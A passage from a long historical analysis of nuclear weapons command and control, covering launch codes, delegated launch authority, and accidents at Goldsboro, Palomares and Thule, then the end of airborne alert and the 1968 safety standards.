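In August 1963 the Pentagon postponed a decision on locks for the Minuteman until it had a feasibility report, according to a summary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The Air Force did install a device that had to "enable" the missiles before they would accept a launch command. Blair claimed that until 1977 its code was 00000000 and that every crew knew it. The story spread widely, and the House Armed Services Committee asked whether it was true. The military replied that a code of eight zeros had never been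 used to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The edition in force in 1973 shows a panel with eight small wheels and lists zeros as their normal setting. The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch beside the wheels, but none for entering a code. The Strategic Air Command replaced these panels in 1977, and a checklist from March 1978 includes a step for inserting an unlock code before turning the switch. The claim that the wheels stayed at zero during an actual launch sequence rests on the memory of Blair and other former crew members.

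According to the command's official history for 1977, as Blair quotes it, the change began with a plan to save money by employing fewer crews. Each officer would have to work more shifts, so the command decided to let one of the two officers sleep on duty. To make up for relaxing the two-person rule, it had to end the control centre's "independent launch capability", which it did by removing the enabling code from the centre. From then on, the code would arrive only with the launch order.

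The Air Force's denial may depend on whether a row of zeros that nobody had to enter counts as a code. Blair's more serious claim was that crews could enable the missiles without receiving anything from outside, and the command's own history supports this. Elliott and Bellovin both repeat the story as fact and treat the device as a PAL, although Elliott points out that no known type of PAL had eight digits. Blair was describing a panel in the control centre, not a lock in the warhead. Before 1977 the two-person rule still constrained a lone officer, but by Blair's account crew members who agreed to launch faced no technical obstacle.

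### Assertive and delegative control

The Minuteman crews had in effect been holding their own code, the arrangement Wiesner had described as a fallback for Europe. Political scientists following Peter Feaver call such a system delegative, because people lower down can use the weapons even if their leaders are dead or out of reach. This favours "always". In an assertive system only those at the top have that ability, so the weapons can't be used if contact is lost, which favours "never".

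President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, as well as the ability to do so. In the mid-1950s the United States had almost no early warning of an attack and no quick way to send a nuclear order. At a meeting in February 1956, Eisenhower asked his advisers to imagine a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack, and suggested that the commander would use every weapon at hand. That April he authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons in response to a major attack if they could not reach the president or had no time to. Knight-Boyle, drawing on declassified papers, shows that Eisenhower worried about giving commanders too much freedom and stayed closely involved in drafting the instructions.

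Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate facing "a substantial Russian military action" could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions that allowed this in place, though he ordered the locks for Europe the following year. The two policies were compatible because a government can give the code to the commanders it has authorised. Until 1968, standing orders also provided for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if China had no part in the attack. In October of that year, all the advisers at a meeting with President Johnson recommended changing this, and he agreed.

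The last known formal delegation ended in 1992. It had allowed the commander of North American air defence to use low-yield weapons over American or Canadian territory, under strict conditions and only after repeated attempts to reach the civilian leadership. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that such authority was withdrawn over the years because "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better communications and warning had also reduced the benefits. The details of past delegations remain largely secret, so the public record may be incomplete.

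A 2024 Pentagon report reaffirmed that only the US president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Land-based missiles could launch about two minutes after their crews receive the order, and submarine missiles after about fifteen. Knight-Boyle warns that the old command network was largely safe from hackers because it had no connection to the internet, but its modern replacement will be more exposed.

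Narang thinks the distinction between assertive and delegative control is too static, because every state that intends to use its weapons must hand over the ability to do so at some point, and he asks when. He thinks the United States did so in peacetime during the Cold War, while Pakistan and North Korea probably would early in a crisis, and China only late in a war. His approach describes the risk better, since a state can look very careful in peacetime but have little control a week into a war. But governments hide these arrangements, and Narang presents his classifications of the smaller nuclear powers as hypotheses.

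### People instead of locks: the Soviet Union and submarine B-59

The Soviet Union relied more on people than on locks. Bellovin describes three-party control by the military, the KGB (the security service) and a political officer. Lewis and Tertrais report that the Soviet system did not let leaders delegate launch authority in advance, except through Perimetr, a last-resort system that Russia inherited. The officers on duty can order a launch if the leadership has activated Perimetr, nuclear weapons have exploded on Russian territory, and all contact with the leaders is lost. Normally, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff prepare the authorisation together. It is unclear whether the minister or the chief could block the president.

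People often cite the submarine B-59 as proof that a second officer can prevent a nuclear war. It was one of four Soviet submarines near Cuba in October 1962, each with a single nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American ships forced it to the surface with practice depth charges, which its crew could hardly tell from real ones. In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed war had begun and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready, but he needed the consent of two other officers, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

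The story comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board. In his published recollection, which the National Security Archive has translated, Savitsky controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov thus describes a consultation, not a veto by Arkhipov. Other witnesses place the crisis after the submarine had surfaced, when an American aircraft flew over with its searchlights on and its guns firing. In the version told by Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway (National Security Archive, 2022). Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

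Peace News summarises an account by the historian Serhii Plokhy, who relies on the torpedo officer, Anatoly Leonenko, and the navigator. In Leonenko's version, the captain did reach the control room and order the torpedo prepared, and Arkhipov shouted to him to stop. Arkhipov spoke about the incident in public only once, in 1997. He did not mention his own part and avoided the question of the nuclear torpedo, but he said that a commander in that position might have dived at once and never learned that the aircraft had fired past him.

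In all the accounts, Savitsky came close to using the weapon, or at least called for it, and in most of them Arkhipov calmed him. They differ on when this happened and how far the order got. No lock or code plays a part in any of them. If Ketov is right, the two-person rule was never really tested, because a blocked stairway gave Arkhipov time to speak.

### Britain, China, India and Pakistan

Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, and each crew has everything it needs to fire them. Only the prime minister can authorise their use. The Ministry of Defence argued in 2007 that coded locks (PALs) were not relevant because so many people on board have to act together. Every new prime minister writes a letter to each of the four submarine commanders to guide them if the government has been destroyed. Past options for the commanders have included retaliating, not retaliating, using their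 own judgement, and placing themselves under allied command.

China, India and Pakistan have relied more on keeping warheads and missiles apart in peacetime, much as the Americans once did with cores and bombs. In China the order would come from the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and one analyst believes missiles and warheads receive separate commands. In India the prime minister decides. Civilian agencies used to hold India's warheads, but a 2017 military doctrine gives control of them to the armed forces' Strategic Forces Command. In Pakistan a committee of ministers and officers decides, by consensus if possible, and a former official has said three people each hold part of the enabling code.

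Storing warheads apart from missiles is least reliable as a safeguard in a crisis, when it is most needed. Narang expects that if India's army mobilised, Pakistan would assemble its short-range missiles and send them into the field with few physical locks, if any, so that an attack on its communications could not prevent their use. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that unintended nuclear escalation becomes more likely when, early in a crisis, a state gives commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons themselves. Missile submarines raise the same problem in peacetime because they have to carry their warheads on patrol.

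China may be giving up the separation of warheads from missiles on land as well. In testimony to the US Congress, Gebara (2026) cited an American assessment that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 silos, and described a shift towards launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land. A missile that must launch within minutes cannot have its warhead in a depot. If the assessment is right, China will have to rely on codes and its crews to prevent unauthorised use of those missiles, and outsiders know little about either.

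## What do the known accidents show about how close weapons came to exploding?

No American weapon has produced a nuclear yield in an accident, but that fact alone puts only a loose upper limit on the risk. The wreckage is better evidence because, after some accidents, investigators took the weapons apart and recorded which safeguards had held and which had failed.

The usual starting point is the Pentagon's list of thirty-two accidents, which researchers from the Departments of Defense and Energy compiled in December 1980 and January 1981. They withheld every overseas location except Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland, where crashes scattered plutonium. They thought it "possible but not likely" that they had missed an early accident, because the services had followed different reporting rules. The Defense Monitor's editors reprinted the list and called its summaries incomplete, uneven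 and vague.

Even these short summaries show how hard it was to predict what a fire would do to a bomb. In January 1958, a B-47 carrying a bomb ready for use caught fire on a runway, almost certainly at Sidi Slimane in Morocco. Firefighters worked for the ten minutes that the rules allowed and then withdrew. The aircraft burned for seven hours without setting off the bomb's high explosive, whereas in the 1950 fire at Fairfield-Suisun, a bomb's high explosive went off after 12 to 15 minutes.

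Lesser incidents were far more common. The journalist Eric Schlosser found in *Command and Control* (2013), a history of American nuclear accidents, that the armed services reported about 130 accidents and incidents a year from 1959. Many were minor, such as a warhead falling four feet from a truck. In a more alarming case, lightning struck a transport aircraft carrying nine warheads, and observers saw a ball of fire pass through the plane from nose to tail.

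A handling mistake can reveal more about a weapon than a crash can. The first entry in DoD's *Accidents and Incidents During the Period 1 July 1957 through 31 March 1967* (1967), a secret list, concerns a training bomb with no live explosive. The crew lowered it from a bomber with its arming plugs in place and its arming wires still attached to the aircraft. The wires pulled out, as they would in a real drop, and the bomb ran through its normal firing sequence and fired its detonators. The list notes very similar accidents with the same result. None of these could have caused an explosion, but they showed that an ordinary mistake could set off the complete firing sequence.

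Much less is known about other countries' accidents. The Soviet Union published no comparable list, and outsiders know mainly about submarines that sank with nuclear weapons aboard, such as K-129 in 1968, K-219 in 1986 and *Komsomolets* in 1989. If a bomb had burned on a Soviet runway, people abroad could easily have missed it.

### Goldsboro, January 1961

On the night of 23–24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert was refuelling over the Atlantic when the tanker's crew saw fuel leaking from its right wing. Bickelman (1961), one of the Sandia and Los Alamos staff who flew to the crash site that day, described what followed in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*. The leak grew until the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes. The wing failed at about 10,000 feet, while the pilot was testing the controls to prepare for landing near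 Goldsboro, North Carolina. Five of the eight people aboard survived. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of nearly four megatons, fell from the aircraft as it broke up.

In a wartime drop with a parachute, a Mark 39 worked like this:

1. The crew pulled out the bomb's safing pins with a lanyard and sent a 28-volt signal that turned the arm/safe switch inside the bomb to "arm".
2. As the bomb left the aircraft, rods pulled out of its case. This triggered a pulse generator, which fired a low-voltage battery and started a 42-second timer.
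3. The parachute opened. Once the bomb had fallen far enough, a pressure switch closed and let current flow through the arm/safe switch to a high-voltage safing switch, which then closed too.
4. When the timer ran out, it fired a 2,500-volt battery, which charged the firing unit through the high-voltage safing switch.
5. The bomb hit the ground, crushing a contact device in its nose, and the firing unit set off the detonators.

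The surviving crew members reported that all the switches were on "safe" when they bailed out. But as the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled the lanyards, and the pins slid out much as if someone in the cockpit had pulled them. Investigators found the parts of the two bombs in the following states.

| Part | Bomb whose parachute opened | Bomb that fell freely |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins | Pulled out | Pulled out |
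| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Timer | Ran its full course | Stopped after 12 to 15 seconds |
| Pressure switch | Closed | Partly closed |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/safe switch | Safe | Never armed, though it read "arm" |
| High-voltage safing switch | Safe | Destroyed on impact |
| Firing unit | Not charged | Not charged |

The free-falling bomb caused more alarm at the site because the men digging it out found its arm/safe switch showing "arm". Laboratory examination showed that the impact had turned the indicator and broken the contacts, so the switch had never closed electrically. The bomb had also hit the ground too soon for its timer to fire the high-voltage battery, so it could not have produced a nuclear explosion even with the switch armed.

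The bomb under the parachute had come much closer to exploding. Bickelman wrote that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally, but also that the arm/safe switch had prevented this one from operating fully. The pins had failed, however, and two other Sandia engineers, de Montmollin and Hoagland, concluded that they could not be relied on in such an accident. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), General Power of the Strategic Air Command had already proposed replacing the lanyards in 1959, for operational reasons. In January 1960 officials had approved a new switch that would have kept even the low-voltage battery from firing, but these two bombs did not yet have it.

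Bombs of this type were designed to explode on contact with the ground, which would have produced heavy fallout. Wellerstein (2013) estimated in *The final switch* that the fallout could have been fatal across nearly a thousand square miles.

### How many safeguards were left?

In 1969 Parker Jones, a supervisor at Sandia, reviewed a popular account of the accident by the physicist Ralph Lapp, who had written that five of the bomb's six safety devices failed. Jones corrected several errors, including a large overstatement of the yield, but agreed that the country had come close to disaster. He counted three failures among four safety devices, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013), and wrote that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. He thought it credible that a short circuit during the break-up could have sent current down the arming line and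 turned the switch. He judged the Mark 39 unsafe for airborne alert, and in a footnote quoted in *USAF Nuclear Accidents prior to 1967*, he said the same of the bombs the Strategic Air Command was using in 1969.

In *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation*, Michael Maggelet (2013), co-author of a book on declassified accident reports, disagrees completely. He argues that three switches still protected the bomb under the parachute: the arm/safe switch, the trajectory-arming switch and the high-voltage safing switch. He adds that the crew had to carry out at least nineteen steps, from two separate positions, to arm and drop a bomb, and that only power from the aircraft, not the bomb's own batteries, could turn the arm/safe switch.

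The released documents settle part of this dispute. The trajectory-arming switch is the pressure switch in the table, and Bickelman found all its contacts closed, so it was no longer blocking anything. The high-voltage safing switch was still safe, but it received its current through the arm/safe switch and would have closed if that switch had been on "arm", so it added no independent protection. The nineteen steps describe how a crew sends the arming signal, and a short circuit could bypass them. Jones was therefore right that only one independent safeguard remained.

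The documents do not show how likely that safeguard was to fail. If Maggelet is right about the batteries, stray current could have reached the switch only before the bomb lost its electrical connection to the aircraft. That period was short, but the aircraft's wiring was tearing apart during it. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein quotes, an engineer mentions some thirty incidents in which this kind of switch had operated by mistake. Maggelet counts about three dozen, which he attributes to damaged connectors, crew errors and faulty control equipment, and he stresses that none of them charged a firing unit. That is reassuring for a bomb sitting in an aircraft, but at Goldsboro the fall had supplied almost everything else the bomb needed to explode. In a secret 1987 review, Sandia's Richard Brodie concluded that there would have been a nuclear explosion if the switch had operated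 by mistake before the break-up.

A B-52 crash near Yuba City, California, seven weeks after Goldsboro gives some support to Jones's worry about short circuits. This plane was also carrying Mark 39 bombs, and they had the new switch set to "safe", but the low-voltage battery in one of them still fired. Military analysts suspected that the impact had shorted a cable and let current bypass the switch, although the bomb did not arm. None of these cases gives a failure rate for the conditions at Goldsboro, and a chance of one in a hundred would fit the evidence about as well as one in ten thousand.

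Counting the steps that remained does not help much either, because each writer chooses what to count. In Lapp's version five of six devices failed, and in Jones's three of four did. Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, said in 1983 that the bomb had gone through six of seven steps, according to KVPR (2013).

### Two accidents in December 1964

On 5 December 1964, technicians checking a Minuteman missile in a South Dakota silo repeatedly removed and reinserted a fuse. This fired a small rocket near the top of the missile, and the nose section, with a 1.2-megaton warhead inside, fell 75 feet to the bottom of the silo. The Air Force was ready to lift it out without waiting for the laboratories' experts. Petersen (1965), in *Report of Minuteman Accident Involving a Mk 11 Re-entry Vehicle*, examined the recovery as a separate hazard because rocket engineers feared that static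 electricity from the hoist might set something off. The crew eventually used a nylon cargo net to isolate the nose section electrically. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Petersen recommended that the laboratories respond to every such accident, whether or not the military asked them to.

Three days later, at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana, a B-58 bomber was taxiing behind another aircraft during an alert exercise. The other aircraft's jet blast and the icy surface sent the B-58 off the taxiway. Its landing gear struck a concrete box, and the bomber caught fire. The navigator ejected but died. Parts of all five nuclear weapons aboard burned, but the contamination stayed in the immediate area.

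The weapons at Bunker Hill had gone from extreme cold into an intense fire. Their designers had not anticipated this combination, according to *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, a Sandia paper (Wolfgang 2012). A part that passes separate cold and fire tests may still crack or short when exposed to one after the other, and engineers cannot list every possible sequence. Wolfgang concluded that engineers needed a systematic way to build in safety instead of preparing each weapon for particular environments. The official summary does not explain which switches or barriers held, so the accident is hard to compare with Goldsboro.

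### Grand Forks and Damascus, September 1980

On 15 September 1980, an engine caught fire on a B-52 standing ground alert at Grand Forks, North Dakota, with hydrogen bombs and short-range nuclear missiles aboard. According to Schlosser, a strong wind blew the flames away from the fuselage for about three hours, until a civilian fire inspector climbed aboard and cut off the fuel. Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore laboratory, later told a closed Senate hearing that if the wind had shifted, the weapons' high explosive could have gone off and spread plutonium over a wide area. The fire never reached the weapons, mostly because of the wind, so the accident provides almost no evidence of how well they would have withstood it. The Pentagon's list of thirty-two accidents does not include this one.

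Three days later, a repairman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket, which fell down the silo, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. The Air Force evacuated the site and called in a team of specialists, but the crews had no effective procedure for preventing an explosion. About eight and a half hours after the puncture, fuel vapour exploded, killing one member of the team and injuring twenty-one other people. The blast threw the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but searchers found it intact, with no radioactive contamination.

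The warhead's survival is encouraging, but it is a single result from a weapon whose behaviour nobody could calculate. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's engineers had found they could not predict how likely some weapons were to detonate in certain accidents. The four they said needed urgent attention included the B28 bomb, the type aboard the B-52 at Grand Forks, and the B53 bomb, a close relative of the Damascus warhead.

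### How the accounts became public

The Air Force immediately told the press that the Goldsboro aircraft had carried two nuclear weapons and that both were safe. Bickelman noted that local newspapers dropped the story after the second day. In its later summary, the Pentagon said that one bomb landed by parachute with little damage and the other broke apart, but it left out how far the arming sequence had gone. Reese's *DoD nuclear mishaps*, written for a military medical course, credits safety devices with preventing the bombs from arming. For years the military insisted that the bombs had never been in danger of detonating, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The US Nearly Nuked North Carolina*.

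Schlosser obtained Jones's memorandum through a freedom-of-information request, and the *Guardian* published it in September 2013. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, released the report by de Montmollin and Hoagland in 2014. In 2021, Government Attic, a website that publishes released documents, obtained a much fuller version of that report, along with Bickelman's. Readers could then check the state of individual switches. Officials still withhold much of Stevens's account of Goldsboro.

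Secrecy and poor reporting also kept people inside the system badly informed. Carl Carlson had to extract accident data from reluctant military services for his safety study in the late 1950s. Brodie's 1987 review states that the high explosive in the free-falling Goldsboro bomb detonated on impact. Investigators had first suspected this because the bomb left a nine-foot-wide crater, but they ruled it out in 1961 after finding the bomb's parts in the hole. The Strategic Air Command's own 1988 history claimed that its alert flights had been free of incidents until 1966. Scott Sagan took this as evidence that the command had forgotten earlier accidents.

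In January 1963 McNamara told officials that "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted nuclear explosions in crashes in North Carolina and Texas. Schlosser identifies the Texas crash as that of a B-47 near Abilene in November 1958, in which the high explosive in the plane's Mark 39 bomb detonated without a nuclear yield. No public record shows how close that bomb came to a nuclear explosion, so McNamara's remark remains partly unexplained.

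## Why did the United States stop keeping armed bombers in the air?

The B-52s that crashed near Goldsboro and Yuba City in 1961 had hydrogen bombs aboard because the Strategic Air Command feared that a surprise Soviet attack might destroy most of its bombers on the ground. Bombers already in the air with their weapons would survive to retaliate. The command's head, General Power, began regular armed flights in 1958. *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (Grant, 2011) reports that crews had flown more than 6,000 of them by early 1961.

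Chrome Dome, the best-known version of the programme, ran from 1961 to 1968. It usually kept up to twelve B-52s in the air, on flights of about 24 hours. Each aircraft generally carried four B28 hydrogen bombs or two larger ones. Kristensen's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* describes three main routes: one over Greenland, one across Spain into the Mediterranean, and one from Alaska across the Pacific towards Japan. During the Cuban missile crisis the command flew as many as 75 armed flights a day.

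Some bomber crews also kept watch on Thule Air Base in Greenland, which housed a radar meant to give early warning of Soviet missiles. An armed B-52 circled above the base around the clock so that, if headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the base had been destroyed.

### Palomares, January 1966

On 16 January 1966 a B-52 left Seymour Johnson Air Force Base in North Carolina on the Mediterranean route. It refuelled twice and flew an orbit near Turkey. The next day, over the Spanish coast, it approached a KC-135 tanker a little too fast while preparing to refuel a third time. The tanker's boom struck the bomber's frame, the left wing snapped off, and both aircraft crashed, killing seven of the eleven people aboard.

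Three of the four bombs landed around the village of Palomares, one near the beach, one in a tomato field and one near a cemetery. The high explosive in two of them went off on impact and scattered plutonium. Searchers recovered the third. The fourth bomb fell into the sea. The Navy sent more than thirty ships and the research submersible *Alvin* to look for it, and raised it on 7 April, after 80 days underwater. It was dented and its tail was slashed, but its switch was still on "safe".

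The United States would neither confirm nor deny the presence of nuclear weapons overseas, a policy that was awkward to maintain while a fleet searched off the beach. Air Force press officers ended up acknowledging that "the thing that is not a bomb" was still missing, according to Unredacted (2013), the National Security Archive's blog. On McNamara's orders, the crew taped over the bomb's serial number and markings once the Navy had it on deck. Photographers took pictures while Spanish officials inspected it.

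More than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the clean-up and shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States. The Spanish government feared another accident and refused to let nuclear-armed aircraft fly over its territory again, calling the idea "out of the question" for the foreseeable future.

### Thule, January 1968

The bomber that crashed at Thule two years later was the one monitoring the radar. The crew had brought extra seat cushions and put them too close to a heat source. When the cushions began to smoke, the crew used up all the fire extinguishers on board. The pilot tried to reach the runway, but the electrical power failed and smoke filled the cabin. The crew bailed out, and six of the seven survived.

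The empty aircraft hit the sea ice about seven and a half miles from the base, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the crash. It appears to have been flying close to the speed of sound and to have come in at a shallow angle, according to a March 1968 department memorandum in the National Security Archive's collection. The ice there was about 30 inches thick.

The Pentagon's public summary says that fire destroyed all four bombs. The State Department adds that their conventional explosive detonated and spread radioactive debris over the ice, without a nuclear detonation. Including the two at Palomares, six weapons had their high explosive detonate in these crashes without a nuclear explosion. This is encouraging, but by the same calculation as for the thirty-two accidents, six cases rule out only a chance of nuclear explosion above about 39% each time a weapon's high explosive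 detonates.

A nuclear explosion at Thule would have been unusually easy to mistake for an attack. The bomber was there so that headquarters could tell a broken radar from a destroyed one. If the radar's signal stopped and the crew reported that the base was intact, officers could look for a technical fault. But if the bomber's own weapons exploded, headquarters might have lost contact with the aircraft and the radar together, with no crew left to report whether it was an accident or an attack. American planners also thought the radar was near the top of the Soviet target list, so its sudden loss would have looked like the way they expected an attack to begin.

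The radar might have survived an explosion seven miles away, and officers might soon have noticed that nothing else was under attack. But for the first few minutes they would have had good reason to believe that an attack had begun. The bomber that the Strategic Air Command kept directly above the radar to help it interpret a loss of contact was also the most likely source of a nuclear accident near Thule.

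### Clearing the ice

The bombs had contained more than 13 pounds of plutonium. By Grant's account, about half of it lay on the blackened streak the crash had left, perhaps half a pound was lodged in the ice, and the rest was in the wreckage. A team of American and Danish officials judged that the contamination was not a hazard to people or wildlife.

The United States wanted to leave the wreckage in place, according to *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026). Danish scientists insisted that all of it be removed, and the Americans agreed because the future of the base might depend on it. One Danish official expressed the principle as "Don't dump your garbage in someone else's doorway", in a document released by the National Security Archive (2025).

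The teams had until summer, when the ice would melt and drop the debris about 800 feet to the seabed. They started in winter darkness, at an average of 25 degrees below zero Fahrenheit. Dog sleds carried the first survey parties until engineers knew that the ice would bear vehicles. In four months the workers collected 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris. The last of 600 containers left by ship on 13 September 1968.

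One piece the searchers did not find was the "spark plug" of one bomb, a rod of uranium-235 from its second stage. A submersible searched the bay for it in August 1968 without success. The BBC later suggested that a whole bomb might have been lost. *The Marshal's Baton* (Christensen 2009), a study for the Danish Institute for International Studies, rejects this. Maggelet, commenting on Unredacted's account, says that the searchers found the gas reservoirs of all four bombs and parts equal to three of the four second stages, an inventory that fits a missing component much better than a missing bomb.

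### What Denmark had and had not agreed to

Denmark had barred nuclear weapons from all its territory, including Greenland, since 1957. On 22 January 1968, the day after the crash and just before a national election, Foreign Minister Tabor said that there were no nuclear weapons in Greenland and that the ban covered its airspace too. The prime minister said much the same two hours later.

American officials thought they had permission to fly nuclear weapons over Greenland. A 1951 defence agreement covered their operations there without mentioning nuclear weapons, and they also had an informal understanding from 1957. In 1961 the Air Force told the Joint Chiefs that there seemed to be no restriction on flying nuclear weapons over Spain or Greenland. The United States also kept weapons on the ground at Thule, with four bombs there for about eight months in 1958 and 48 air-defence weapons from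 December 1959 until the summer of 1965.

Nobody had told the Danish government about the armed flights, but it knew that B-52s often crossed Greenland and that some, presumably carrying nuclear weapons, had made emergency landings at Thule. The American embassy in Copenhagen urged Washington to stress that the crashed bomber had been "diverted" to Thule and had not been on a routine flight there. This became the official story, which Kristensen calls a lie. It was true that the crew had tried to land only because of the fire, but the story hid the daily patrol overhead.

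After four months of talks, the two governments reached a new private agreement that reaffirmed Greenland would be free of nuclear weapons in peacetime but allowed them to be brought in during a defence emergency. The United States had fought to regain its overflight and storage rights, but had to accept consulting Denmark before using either. In public, Denmark restated its ban and the United States declined to comment.

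### Who wanted the flights to end?

The Strategic Air Command ordered the nuclear weapons off its airborne alert aircraft on 22 January 1968, long before those talks ended. It could act quickly partly because the argument about the flights was already several years old. According to Unredacted, senior Defense Department officials had been trying to end the programme, and the Thule crash gave them the opportunity.

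*The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1965-1968* (Poole, 2012), the Chiefs' official history, describes both sides of a wider dispute over how much the country still needed bombers. McNamara judged the nuclear forces by whether they could absorb an attack and still destroy a set share of Soviet cities, people and industry. His analysts found that a fraction of the planned forces would be enough, so he wanted to retire older B-52s early and refused to approve full development of a new bomber.

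The Joint Chiefs thought this test too narrow, because it measured little of how the United States would fare in a nuclear war. They also wanted bombers as a hedge in case the missiles proved vulnerable or did not work, which was a reasonable worry. In the spring of 1966 the head of the Strategic Air Command reported that missile reliability had risen from 35% to 64% since January 1964. The trend favoured McNamara, but about one missile in three was still unreliable.

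In July 1966 McNamara proposed to cut the share of bombers on ground alert from 53% to 43%. The Chiefs asked him to keep the old rate, and he refused. These papers cover the bomber force as a whole and ground alert, but not the argument over the airborne flights. Still, a defence secretary who doubted the need for bombers on ground alert had little reason to keep a few in the air.

Grant writes that the command had already cut the flights from twelve aircraft to four by the time of the Palomares crash, because the country had more Minuteman missiles and better early warning. If that dating is right, Palomares did not cause the first large cut.

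Flying fewer missions reduced the risk of a crash, but a rough calculation suggests that the command should have expected another accident if it kept flying them for long. If it flew twelve missions a day from January 1961 until Palomares, and four a day for the next two years, it made about 25,000 flights. Four ended in crashes, at Goldsboro, Yuba City, Palomares and Thule. One crash in about 6,000 flights is a modest risk for any single crew, but at that rate twelve flights a day would lead to a crash about every seventeen months, and four a day to one about every four years.

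### Accidents, money, missiles or allies?

According to Reese, the official explanation is that the United States stopped the flights because of the accidents at Palomares and Thule, the rising cost of keeping bombers constantly in the air, and the arrival of missiles that could respond quickly and survive an attack.

Missiles best explain why the United States could do without the flights. At the start of 1965 the Strategic Air Command had 698 Minuteman missiles in hardened silos, and by the middle of that year the Navy had 29 missile submarines with sixteen launchers each. By 1966 the airborne alert consisted of four bombers with four bombs each, so it added about as many weapons as one submarine, with a much higher risk of accidentally dropping them on people.

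Schelling's argument that airborne alert made accidental war less likely also weakened once submarines and missile silos could relieve much of the pressure to shoot first without daily flights over other countries.

But missiles do not explain why the flights stopped when they did, because they were already deployed in January 1966 and the flights continued for two more years. Cost does not explain the timing either. Reese mentions it without giving a figure, and although B-52s were also needed for bombing in Southeast Asia, that demand had been growing gradually since 1965. The order to stop came the day after a crash, which almost certainly triggered it. An accident alone was not enough to end the programme, however, because it had continued after the Palomares accident scattered plutonium around a village.

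Allied politics made the second crash more damaging than the first. Two of the three main routes crossed the territory of friendly countries. Spain had closed its airspace to nuclear flights after Palomares, and on the day of the order the American ambassador in Copenhagen warned that the repercussions in Denmark might be severe. Denmark obtained its eventual terms too late for them to have caused the decision, but officials could easily foresee trouble. The most likely explanation is that missiles had made the flights dispensable, and that after Thule their defenders could not point to enough benefit to outweigh another diplomatic crisis.

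### What continued afterwards

The order removed the bombs but did not end the flights. In 1969 the Strategic Air Command still had unarmed planes watching Thule, on a route that avoided Greenland's airspace. The crews needed a view of the base and a working radio to report whether it had been destroyed, but they did not need bombs. Other bombers stayed loaded on ground alert until 1991, so an aircraft fire could still endanger nuclear weapons, as one did at Grand Forks in 1980. In March 1968 the Pentagon also set numerical safety standards for the weapons.

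The people who cleaned up had to wait much longer for a settlement. The Air Force tracked a group of Palomares workers, known as the "High 26", who might have had more serious exposure to plutonium. In 2001 it reviewed the samples again and concluded that exposure had been minimal. Congress was more generous when it passed the PACT Act in 2022. The government now presumes that certain cancers in veterans of either clean-up are related to their service, so veterans with those cancers no longer have to prove how much radiation they received.

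Some of the contaminated soil remained at Palomares. In October 2015 Spain and the United States signed a statement of intent to remove more of it and ship it to America, but they left the binding agreement for later negotiation. At Thule, surveys in 1968 found no significant effect on birds, mammals or marine life, but political questions persisted. Former Thule workers pressed for answers, as Kristensen (2004) recounts in *Denmark's Thulegate*, and in 1995 the Danish government commissioned a history of the American nuclear flights. The historians published two volumes in 1997 but had no privileged access to the American archives.

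## How is a weapon kept from exploding in a crash or a fire?

Ending the airborne alert made crashes rarer, but loaded bombers still stood on runways, and trucks and transport aircraft still carried weapons between sites, so some weapons would eventually fall or burn. On 14 March 1968, less than eight weeks after the crash at Thule, Carl Walske wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission to state how small the chance of a nuclear explosion in such an accident had to be. Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, which passed the Pentagon's requirements to the commission.

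Until then, officials had been quoting safety figures that nobody could compare. Weaver explains that some agencies calculated the chance of a nuclear explosion once an accident had happened, while others multiplied that figure by the chance of the accident. Suppose a bomber crashes once in 10,000 flights and its bomb explodes in one crash out of 100. The risk is one in 100 by the first method and one in a million by the second. Walske's limit for accidents assumes that the accident has already happened.

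### The limits of 1968

The letter limits the probability that malfunctioning parts cause a premature nuclear detonation:

- in normal conditions, to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime;
- in an abnormal environment, to one in a million for each accident or exposure.

Normal conditions are those in which the weapon must stay reliable. Examples in the Department of Defense handbook include a two-inch drop in a container and temperatures from -180°F to 155°F. After a plane crash, a lightning strike or a shipboard fire, the weapon no longer has to work, but it must not explode.

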